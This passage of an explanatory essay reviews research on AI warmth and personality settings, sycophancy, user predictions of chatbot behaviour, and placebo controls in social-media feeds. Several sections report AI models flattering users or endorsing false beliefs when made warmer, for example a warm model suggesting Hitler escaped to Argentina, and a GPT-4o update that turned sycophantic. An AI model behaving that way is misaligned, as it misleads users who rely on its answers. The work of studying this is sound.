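They also prompted models to respond warmly to emotions and be direct about facts. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini stayed within about a point of its best mathematics score and did better on trivia than with any other prompt. A provider could therefore make the side effect of "warmer" much smaller by writing the hidden instruction carefully, though users would see the same word on the slider either way.

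*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) prompted models to adopt more or less agreeable personas and measured how often they endorsed the user's opinions. More agreeable personas were generally more sycophantic, but the strength of the relationship varied widely between models, and in some it was absent or reversed. In some models, any explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. The paper recommends adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas.

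None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's warmth setting. Its description refers to sounding kind and friendly, which is milder than the Oxford prompt's instruction to act as someone's closest friend, so the effect on accuracy could be smaller than in the experiments or too small to detect. OpenAI could test this by asking the same factual questions at More, Default and Less, with and without a false belief in the user's message.

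### How "the same capabilities" can be true and uninformative

Capability tests use clear questions, so they don't measure how a model tends to respond when the right answer would contradict or disappoint the person asking. When GPT-4o was made warmer, its mathematics score barely changed, from 85.9% to 86.7%, and its general knowledge score fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%. But when users stated a false belief, its share of wrong answers rose from about one in ten to one in six.

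In one Oxford example of such an error, the researchers asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model replied that many believe he did escape, and that declassified American documents support the idea. The warm model may still have been able to pick the correct answer in a history test.

OpenAI's promise about warmth could therefore be true even if the setting makes false answers more common. Users who read that the capabilities are the same might reasonably conclude that the answers are equally reliable, but the Oxford results show that this doesn't follow.

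OpenAI has itself been misled by good test results. On April 25, 2025, it released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests before release generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy to its release tests.

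This was an update for everyone, not a setting that people chose. But if a company with full access to its model could miss such a change, users who try a warmth slider on a few questions will probably miss it too.

### Newer models and the separation of style from substance

The five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and newer ones may handle warmth better. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it felt too formal. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI described the changes as subtle, such as adding "Good question", and said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures, but a little added friendliness plausibly does less harm than the thorough retraining in the Oxford experiment.

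Tests of models from 2026 show that style and substance still affect each other. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to prioritize accuracy. The accuracy prompt made all eight less sycophantic. In conversations designed to test for sycophancy, it also made seven of them more likely to withhold validation the user deserved. In a smaller test of four models, two still had this problem when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

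*FIGS* tested a request for accuracy alone, which made the assistant colder as a side effect, but did not test a request for more warmth. A user who asked for accuracy might take the coldness as a sign that the replies had become more honest, when some of it was a failure to acknowledge what she had got right.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured style (emotional validation and hedging) separately from substance (whether a model accepted the user's view of a problem or gave up its own position). They gave nine models a short profile of an invented user, with details such as age, job and personality, rather than a warmth setting. A judge model then compared the replies with ones written without a profile, so a share of 50% means the profile made no difference.

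| Request | Trait | Share of comparisons in which the reply with a profile showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 27% |
| Judgment of the user's conduct | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Judgment of the user's conduct | Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 51% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70% |

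The profiles made the models more sympathetic when giving advice, and also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. When judging whether the user had behaved badly, the models became more sympathetic without assigning blame any differently. In debates, however, they became more open to the user's opinion. On factual questions, the profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy.

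In a check with one Qwen model, a few demographic facts were enough to increase its openness in debates. Neutral text of no personal relevance had no significant effect, so the increase did not come from the extra text alone. Like the win rates for prompted styles, the percentages don't show how large the increases were.

Results were more mixed in longer debates, where Kelley and Riedl had the Qwen model defend a position through ten rounds of objections from a second copy. Providing the opponent's profile did not significantly change how often the defending copy gave in, but objections that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience made it give in more often.

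These results come from testing profiles rather than a warmth slider, so they can't predict what a slider would do. However, they show that a model can add sympathy without agreeing more, and that whether it does depends on the conversation. Kelley and Riedl warn that real users may not notice the difference between sympathy and agreement, because a reply full of empathy and hedging can seem to agree even when a careful reading shows that it disagrees.

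## Experiments with users: predicting what a setting will do

Kelley and Riedl's warning is about replies a user has already received. Choosing a setting is harder, because the user has to judge replies she hasn't seen. Researchers have tested users' predictions much less than they have tested models. In the most direct experiment, participants wrote instructions for a chatbot, instead of setting a slider, and predicted how the chatbot would behave.

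### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters. Before chatting, they predicted the chatbot's character on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as sycophantic to honest and serious to funny. They then had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot and could revise the prompt during that time.

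The researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits, for 16 in all, and dropped "toxic" because no chatbot showed any. On all 15 remaining traits, people who predicted more of the trait tended to get more of it. The correlation was 0.68 for empathy. With 80 people, the correlation for each of the other traits must have been at least about 0.36 to reach the significance level the researchers found.

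But participants got the amount wrong on 11 of the 15 traits. The table shows nine of these errors, in standard deviations.

| Scale | Overestimated | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic to honest | Honest (1.06) | Sycophantic (0.42) |
| Serious to funny | Funny (1.04) | Serious (1.82) |
| Formal to casual | Casual (1.06) | Formal (0.35) |
| Hallucinatory to factual | Factual (0.98) | |
| Unempathetic to empathetic | Empathetic (0.74) | |
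| Discouraging to encouraging | Encouraging (1.19) | |

The other two errors were small. Participants expected their chatbots to be slightly more antisocial and slightly less respectful than they measured.

Karny and colleagues interpret these results as an optimism bias, because people expected the chatbot to be more honest, accurate and empathetic than it was, and less sycophantic. But people also expected it to be funnier and more casual than it was, which is neither better nor worse, so they may have pictured a livelier character.

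Participants thus had fair ranking accuracy but poor calibration. But the ranking is of different people's chatbots, not of settings that one person compared.

### Whether the measured amounts are right

The researchers calculated each trait score from the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, at the end of the system prompt. Nobody judged what these chatbots wrote. The researchers found a direction for each trait by the same kind of subtraction that activation steering uses, and scored a prompt by how far its activations extended along that direction. They then divided each score by the most extreme score from a set of test prompts, which another model had written to express the trait as strongly as possible.

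The division can create errors in amount. Suppose three users' predictions for honesty are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the final scale, and their chatbots' raw scores are 1, 2 and 3.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted honesty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Measured honesty if the top test prompt scored 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Measured honesty if the top test prompt scored 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

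The users' predictions and chatbots are the same in both cases, but the users look perfectly calibrated in one and far too optimistic in the other. The correlation is 1 both times, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change it.

Prompt length may have caused such a distortion. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Their test prompts were one to five sentences long, so the most extreme scores probably came from the short ones. A participant who wrote a long prompt could look too optimistic just because of its length.

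Dividing by too large a number makes people seem to overestimate everything, so it can't explain the largest error, which was underestimating seriousness. A misplaced zero could explain it. For example, if a neutral prompt already scores slightly toward the sycophantic end, users will seem to expect too much honesty and too little sycophancy. Three of the scales in the table of errors show this pattern, and the scoring method doesn't ensure that zero means neutral.

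Some of the scores are also imprecise. To check them, the researchers generated prompts that asked for five levels of each trait. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight scales, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The finding that people overestimate factual accuracy therefore depends on the weakest of these measures. The researchers also acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to a 0-to-1 scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

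For these reasons, the correlations deserve more confidence than the errors in amount. Even the correlations may not carry over to sliders, because the participants had written the instructions themselves and the analysis combines traits they asked for with traits they didn't. Someone who moves a warmth slider to More sees one word but not the instruction behind it, so she has less information for predicting side effects.

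### Whether a display or a conversation helps

Of the 80 participants, 42 also saw a circular chart of their chatbot's measured traits before chatting. They rated the chart very helpful (5.98 out of 7), and after the conversation they trusted their chatbot more than the other participants did (5.60 out of 7 against 5.13). But they did not revise their designs more (1.64 prompts on average against 1.58), and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

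The evidence on trust is weak. The difference in trust was the only significant one (p = 0.042) among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other over the session. The experiment also can't show whether seeing the chart would have made participants' predictions more accurate, because they made those predictions before they saw it.

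The same team tested this in a larger experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The 246 participants each read a finished system prompt, either for a helpful assistant or for a bold character willing to play any role. They then rated six traits from −10 to 10, chatted for ten minutes, and rated the traits again.

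In the first of two sessions, users saw no chart, and chatting did not bring their ratings closer to the model's scores. The typical error grew from 5.7 to 6.3 points for the assistant and from 6.3 to 7.1 for the role-player. These figures compare the ratings before and after chatting with the scores at the start of the conversation. It is fairer to compare the later ratings with the average score over the whole conversation, but the errors are still 6.4 and 6.9.

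The scores again came from activations, which can conflict with how replies read. One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative throughout, so the rating counted as a very large error. The researchers argue that activations can reveal a disposition that the text conceals, but they also note that the replies read as supportive. How replies read is much of what a user wants to know when choosing a setting, and the participant may have been right about that.

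In the second session, some people saw a chart, and their ratings came about a third of a standard deviation closer to the model's scores. A chart that changed with each message helped more than a fixed one. The charts helped partly because they showed the same kind of scores that the researchers used to mark the ratings. Karny and colleagues respond that participants had to sum up a whole conversation and could not just copy a number. But anyone who watched the changing chart had seen most of the numbers that went into the answer.

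People who never saw a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the model, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while people who saw one did not. The conversations produced confidence without accuracy if activations are the right standard, but some of that confidence may have been justified if users care mainly about how replies read. Trust also rose only among people without a chart, which casts further doubt on the earlier finding that a chart increases trust.

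### Sliders with previews

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) studied how people use sliders that change pictures instead of text. In an online experiment, 138 people used one to ten sliders at a time to make computer-generated faces match target faces. Each person did seven tasks with plain sliders and seven with sliders that had previews, strips of five small images showing how the face would look at different positions. Moving one slider updated the previews on all the others, so users did not have to work out how the sliders would combine.

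More sliders made the task harder by every measure. Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by about 19% and the time by about 23 seconds, and left the final face further from the target. It also cut the odds of a higher rating by about a third on each of four questions: how easy the individual sliders were to interpret, how confident people felt, how easily they could decide which slider to move, and how easily they could decide how far to move it.

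Each added slider cut the odds of finding the sliders easy to interpret by about a third, so if 80% of people found one slider easy (odds of 4 to 1), about 43% would find five easy (0.76 to 1). Tasks with more sliders always came later, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop, although practice should have helped. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders. ChatGPT has five style controls, counting the base personality, but their labels should make them easier to understand. The face sliders had no labels, and participants who suggested improvements most often asked for them.

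Previews changed how people used the sliders more than they improved the results. With plain sliders, people at first moved further from the target because they were testing what each slider did. With previews, they skipped this stage. They made about 17% fewer adjustments and overshot the right position about 28% less often, and the advantage grew with the number of sliders. Yet previews had no significant overall effect on speed, the accuracy of the final face or the share of tasks completed. Looking at the previews took time, and the images needed 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update.

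A preview can therefore replace some trial and error without improving the result. It may also work better for faces than for chatbots, because a face shows most of its changes at once and these participants had a target to compare it with. A sample reply can show a chatbot user the tone and length a setting produces, but not how often the setting leads to a wrong answer.

### Sliders for personality and style

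In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight labeled personality sliders, including Decency, Vibrancy and Subservience. Each slider had five steps, which allowed 390,625 combinations. The software put the slider values and a description of each level into the prompt for GPT-4.1. Participants set all eight sliders before each of three conversations and could then change one slider after each reply.

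Most participants said the traits came out as intended. But one found it "hard to imagine" what all the sliders would do together, and others asked for a title or visual summary of the combined result. In conversations about a nightmare, 63% of participants changed direction, for example by starting with high settings and then reducing them. This suggests their first choices often didn't produce what they wanted. A quarter of participants reported that the sliders made little difference. The study had no placebo control, so it can't show how much of the change the others noticed came from the sliders.

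*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) measured how people worked as well as what they thought. The software creates new sliders for each writing task. A model writes 30 versions of a text, the software finds up to three directions in which the model's activations vary most, and a second model names them. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance. Moving a slider steers the first model along that slider's direction.

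Sixteen people revised five texts with these sliders and the same five by typing requests.

| | Typed requests | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median number of revisions per text | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median mental demand (out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median rating of own success (out of 7) | 6 | 6 |

Sliders clearly saved time and effort. It is less certain whether they produced equally good texts, because only the writers rated their success. Nine participants said sliders gave them more control and seven said typing did. They split evenly on which method they would use for their own writing. The researchers had told them not to combine the two methods, in order to isolate the effect of the sliders, but several said they would have liked to.

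On average, the writers found the sliders fairly predictable. They gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 both to the statement that the text changed as they expected and to the accuracy of the labels. The median was 4.5 for the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described, and these ratings were not reliably above neutral, so the writers had apparently noticed some side effects. Thirteen writers also used a view that highlighted the differences between versions, so many were checking the changes instead of relying only on the labels.

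However, the writers gave those ratings after seeing the results, so they may have misremembered what they expected. The ratings show that the writers could make sense of the changes afterward, which is easier than predicting them.

The experiment also found that a slider can help someone discover a preference even if she cannot predict the slider's exact effect. Fifteen of the 16 writers said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in words, although all of them wanted to make those changes once they saw the sliders. One wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable but had not known how to describe this until the Dissonance slider appeared.

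### When the steps are out of order

A user's prediction can also fail because the setting doesn't work as labeled. For *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built a chatbot with a slider from 1 to 5 for the complexity of its answers. Sixteen people, mostly from scientific and technical fields, used it to learn about unfamiliar scientific topics.

Thirteen of the 16 participants liked being able to adjust the complexity. When turning it down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. But ten said the levels should be more distinct, and six of those could barely tell level 1 from 2 or level 4 from 5. The published results cover what participants said about the answers but not how much they learned from them.

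Panigrahi and August then tested whether models could produce five ordered levels. For each of 98 scientific questions, they asked several models for five versions of an answer, aimed at readers from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at every step.

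| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 46 | 33 | 87 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 6 |

The 16 participants had used GPT-5 mini, which did not raise all three measures at every step for any question. The first step raised jargon for 88% to 100% of questions, depending on the model. Later steps did so less reliably. When GPT-5.1 went from level 4 to level 5, jargon rose for only 28% of questions, so a user who reasonably expected level 5 to have the most technical language would usually have been wrong.

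Requiring every measure to rise at all four steps is a strict test, and a reader may not notice a small drop in jargon. Longer text can also be simpler, because it may explain a term that a shorter version only mentions. Results improved when the researchers widened the range of readers to run from a child to an expert. Jargon then rose at every step for up to 80% of questions, but all three measures did so for at most 34%.

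Length was by far the most consistent of the three measures, and it is the easiest for a user to see. A user who sees the answers get longer as she moves the slider may conclude that the slider works, even when the longer answers are no more technical.

### A missing experiment

None of these researchers asked people to predict a labeled slider's side effects before using it. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 also found no such experiment, though it did not cover older work or papers published only in journals. Research on similar controls has looked at other questions. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), for example, 12 people compared on-screen preference controls with ordinary prompting, and the researchers asked whether the controls helped them inspect a change's effects after making it.

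Neither experiment by Karny and colleagues measured how well people predict a setting's effect on the replies themselves, but an experiment that did would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a warmth setting and a few sample questions, and ask how much each step would change the friendliness, length and accuracy of the replies and how often the chatbot would agree with a false statement. They could then generate replies at every step, have human judges rate the tone, and check the facts against an answer key. Asking people to predict again after a period of use would show what they had learned.

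No user would do this perfectly, since even the computer forecasts of steering effects could not say how much a behavior would change.

### What people can learn by trying a setting

People who can't predict a setting's effects may still learn them by using it. How well this works depends on how large the effect is and how often it appears.

Users can easily learn how a setting affects reply length. Suppose replies average 200 words at one setting and 150 at another, with a standard deviation of 30 words at each. About half a dozen replies per setting would usually be enough to detect the difference. Users should also notice a marked change of tone quickly, since it appears in almost every reply.

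A change in the rate of factual errors is much harder to notice. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o answered 8.2% of plain questions incorrectly before warmth training and 12.2% after it. If a user asked each version ten different questions of this kind and recognized every mistake, the chances of each outcome would be as follows:

| Outcome of the comparison | Chance |
|---|---|
| The warm version makes more mistakes | 46% |
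| Both make the same number | 30% |
| The warm version makes fewer mistakes | 24% |

She is more likely than not to miss the difference or get it backward, and in 27% of cases the warm version makes no mistakes. She would need about 900 questions per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Someone may well ask that many over a year, but few people check every answer and keep a tally, and the model may change in the meantime.

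Some side effects also appear only under certain conditions. The warm Oxford models made extra errors when a user stated a false belief, which someone who tried them only with neutral questions would miss. A "less cautious" agent may handle a hundred routine emails well before it reaches one it should have asked about. Karny and colleagues also say that problems with chatbots may arise only in conversations users never try while testing, although their experiment did not test this.

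Users have to fill these gaps by generalizing from what they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong changed their beliefs about where else it would succeed. People generalized in consistent ways that a computer could predict. But the models' strengths did not follow the same pattern, so more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

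A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A user trusts a weak model only with spelling, where it is right 95% of the time, and gains an average of 0.5 points per task. She then sees a stronger model answer a difficult legal question and trusts it with both spelling and legal citations. It gets 99% of the spelling right but only 70% of the citations. She gains an average of 0.9 points per spelling task and loses 2 per citation, so if she does equal numbers of each, she loses an average of 0.55 points per task. The stronger model is better at spelling and may be better at citations too, but she does worse with it because seeing it answer the legal question led her to trust it with citations.

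Vafa and colleagues compared models, not settings, but trying out a setting can lead users to generalize in the same way. Someone who turns up the warmth and gets correct answers about a few capital cities may then trust the setting with questions about her medication. In the Oxford study, however, warmth training did more harm to medical answers than to trivia answers.

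## Feeling in control when a setting has little effect

People can learn from trying a setting only if they can tell whether it did anything. This is hardest with a placebo control, such as a creativity slider that adjusts temperature for a model on which temperature has no effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that some crosswalk buttons and elevator "close door" buttons also do nothing. A setting can also have a real effect that is much smaller than its label suggests.

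Most of the evidence on whether users notice comes from social media.

### A slider that shuffled the posts

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, ran two studies, one with interviews and one online, of people using controls for a social media feed. One control was a slider labeled "popularity". The working version filtered posts by popularity, and the placebo version ordered them randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale.

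Users often blamed themselves when the feed did not match what they expected, even if the control was random. Someone who sets an assistant's warmth to More and gets a curt reply might similarly decide that she worded her question badly and keep trusting the setting.

Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they ran a similar test on 762 American adults. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two conversations, or no control. The groups' average satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Among 123 people who read their own Twitter feeds, those with a working slider were no more satisfied on average than those without one.

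The slider in the 2018 study may have been more useful than a placebo should be, because people saw ten posts at a time and moving the slider was a way to see more. In the later study, people could keep scrolling.

Hsu and colleagues also tested why a placebo slider might please people. Clicking on something, having a control without using it, or seeing the posts in random order did not noticeably increase satisfaction. The results best fit an explanation based on users' expectations. People who used either slider felt slightly more in control, and people who felt in control were more satisfied. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. This part of the evidence is weaker because participants chose whether to use the slider. Fewer than a third did, and they may have been the ones who expected more from it.

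The two studies found different effects of a placebo on user satisfaction, but in both, people were about as satisfied with a fake slider as with a real one. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a setting works. Trust is also poor evidence, because people in Karny and colleagues' first experiment trusted their chatbot more after seeing a chart of its traits but didn't feel better able to predict its behavior.

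### Whether choosing creates the illusion

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who received one. Psychologists took this as evidence of an "illusion of control", in which merely having a choice makes people feel more likely to get what they want.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) doubt that choice has this effect. Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may have kept the ticket they had picked because they liked the picture. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing rarely made anyone more optimistic. In one, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from 1 to 6. They bet 21 cents on average whether or not they had picked the number themselves.

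When choosers did seem more optimistic, it was because of a belief they already held. Suppose 30 of every 100 people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 will hold the ticket they believe in, but if the tickets are handed out at random, only about 10 will. The choosers will be more hopeful on average, even though choosing did not change what anyone believed.

This suggests that moving a slider does not by itself make people think it works. But the lottery players knew that every number had the same chance, whereas a slider's label indicates that its positions have different effects. If users of a placebo slider think it works, they probably got the idea from the label.

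### How a description changes the conversation

Beliefs about a chatbot can also change what it writes. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an MIT experiment in which 300 people talked to a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and judged it as a mental health companion. The researchers told one group that the program had no motives, another that it had learned to be empathetic, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. These descriptions did not affect which program people got. Half talked to OpenAI's GPT-3 and half to ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that follows fixed rules.

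People tended to judge GPT-3 in line with the description they had heard. Those who thought it was caring became more positive toward it, while those who expected manipulation became more negative, and GPT-3's replies then shifted in the same direction as the user's. The effect did not appear with ELIZA, perhaps because its fixed rules left it less able to pick up a user's tone.

A slider's label can shape what a user expects from a chatbot. Suppose a warmth setting does nothing, and a user moves it to More. Expecting a kinder assistant, she may write more kindly, and the model may answer in the same tone. The transcript would then be warmer, and she and other readers could conclude that the setting had worked.

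Hsu and colleagues describe a similar case from the dating site OkCupid, which around 2014 showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of the true scores. Users who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw a low one. A made-up score could therefore look accurate because people acted on it.

A user could test a setting fairly by writing ten questions in advance and having a friend toss a coin before each one to choose the setting. If she guesses the setting correctly for at least nine of them, luck is an unlikely explanation, because random guessing does that well only about 1% of the time. Few people will go to this trouble, and a good score would show only that the setting changes something the user can see.

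### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube lets viewers reject videos with buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested how well four of these controls work. For the study, *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos.

*Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment, in which Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals. In the fifth, it sent nothing, so the button was a placebo. Research assistants then judged whether the videos in about 40,000 pairs were too similar to each other. Each pair contained a video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to the same person.

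In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same controls with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried up to 40 times to get rid of that topic using one method. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Those who had used a control against unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

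| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

(Disliking a recommended video cut the topic's share by 30%, and disliking one the account had already watched cut it by 45%.)

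The two tests disagree most about "Not interested", which came last in Mozilla's and first in the other. One reason may be that the automated accounts did nothing but reject a single topic, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched videos like those they had rejected. The tests also covered different parts of the site. The 88% applies only to the homepage, and none of the controls significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues used only 20 accounts per method, five for each topic, and collected ten homepage recommendations from each account, so their percentages are rough.

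According to Tubefilter (2022), a YouTube spokeswoman said that Mozilla's study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". Tubefilter adds that the volunteers may not be typical users and that Mozilla competes with Google, YouTube's owner, in web browsers. The use of volunteers limits how far the percentages apply to other people, but it does not explain the differences between the groups, because Mozilla assigned volunteers to them at random.

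Liu and colleagues conclude that users misjudge the buttons, because users rate "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which was more effective in their test. But the users' ranking matches the one from Mozilla's experiment except for the order of the last two controls, which were nearly tied. If Mozilla's figures are closer to ordinary use, people who had tried the buttons ranked them well. Their calibration looks worse, since 4.10 out of 5 is high for a button that stopped fewer than half of the unwanted videos, although the scale has no units, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

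People may rate "Don't recommend channel" highly because they can check part of what it does. After Liu and colleagues' accounts used it, the rejected channels made up at most 2% of the homepage, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16% to 24%. A viewer who sees the channel disappear may assume the button also removed the topic.

DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of the people in Mozilla's survey felt that the controls made no difference. Mozilla agreed with them, although every control had some effect. Some of the effects were too small for one person to detect. In the placebo group, Mozilla's software classified about 2.3% of all pairs as too similar. If "Not interested" prevents 11% of those, the figure falls to about 2.0%. One viewer would need roughly 50,000 pairs with the button and as many without it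 to detect that change reliably.

### Controls on TikTok and Facebook

A newer audit shows that the same button can work well for one account and poorly for another. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated TikTok accounts to receive videos on a topic and then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. The copies started out alike, so the researchers could compare different ways of getting rid of the topic.

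In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them reduced this to 16%, and marking them "Not interested" reduced it to 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown any interest in cooking. But the "Not interested" button was clearly better than skipping in only ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In five of the 15, an account that stopped using the button and started watching the videos again soon got significantly more of them than one that kept using it.

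Two people who used the button the same way could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to feeds, used "Not interested" more than any other form of explicit feedback, but some said platforms responded to it slowly or poorly. Kaplan and colleagues accept such reports, because a statistically significant effect can still fall short of what users expect.

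Users can also misjudge a control that works as designed. In *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (2012), Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin asked 65 Facebook users what they wanted to share and with whom, then compared the answers with their actual privacy settings. All 65 had at least one mismatch. Facebook was following the settings, but they were not what the users thought they were. Labels can cause the same kind of error. Hsu and colleagues mention Facebook users who turned off ads based on data from partners and thought this would also stop Facebook from tracking them.

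### How chance hides a change in errors

Chance can hide a rise in errors, as the comparison of two versions of GPT-4o showed, and it can also make a placebo seem to work. Suppose a setting raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 17%, about the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. If a user asks one question before the change and one after, she has a 76% chance of getting two right answers or two wrong ones, and so seeing no difference.

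Asking ten questions at each setting is not much better. She can expect 1.0 errors before the change and 1.7 after. The table shows what she might find if she recognizes every error, and compares this with a placebo setting that leaves the error rate at 10%.

| Errors after the change | Setting raises the error rate to 17% | Setting does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| More than before | 55% | 34% |
| As many as before | 24% | 31% |
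| Fewer than before | 21% | 34% |

Even if the setting does nothing, the number of errors will differ in more than two thirds of such tests. She is only 1.6 times as likely to find more errors with a harmful setting as with a placebo. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, finding more errors should make her only about 61% sure that the setting does harm. She would need about 370 answers at each setting to detect the difference reliably.

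Expectations make this worse, because people tend to notice and remember what fits their beliefs. A user who turned on a setting labeled "more accurate" would probably credit the setting if she found fewer errors, but might blame the questions if she found more.

### What is easier to see in an assistant than in a feed

Users of assistants are probably harder to fool than users of feeds. They can ask the same question at two settings and compare the replies, which makes changes in tone and length easy to see. Feed users never see the posts that another setting would have shown them, which is why Kaplan and colleagues had to copy accounts.

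That advantage does not apply to error rates or to an agent's rare but serious actions, so a placebo slider labeled "fewer made-up facts" could go unnoticed for as long as a placebo setting in a feed.

A visible change can also lead people to assume a change they can't see, much as a YouTube viewer might think a topic is gone because one channel has disappeared. If the compliments stop, the woman with the business plan may assume that the assistant has also become more critical. She could test this by putting known mistakes into plans and counting how many the assistant catches at More and at Less, but she would need a lot of plans.

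## Whether choosing a setting counts as informed consent

Suppose a user sets her assistant to be warm, asks about her medication and gets a wrong answer. If she complains, the provider might reply that she picked the setting herself, so the trade-off between kindness and accuracy was hers to make. That reply treats moving a slider as a form of consent. The case against it has four steps:

1. An assistant's trade-offs are legitimate because the user set them.
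2. A choice makes a trade-off legitimate only if the person choosing understands its material consequences, meaning those that could reasonably have changed her mind.
3. Users often cannot predict those consequences.
4. So users' choices do less to justify an assistant's behavior than providers claim.

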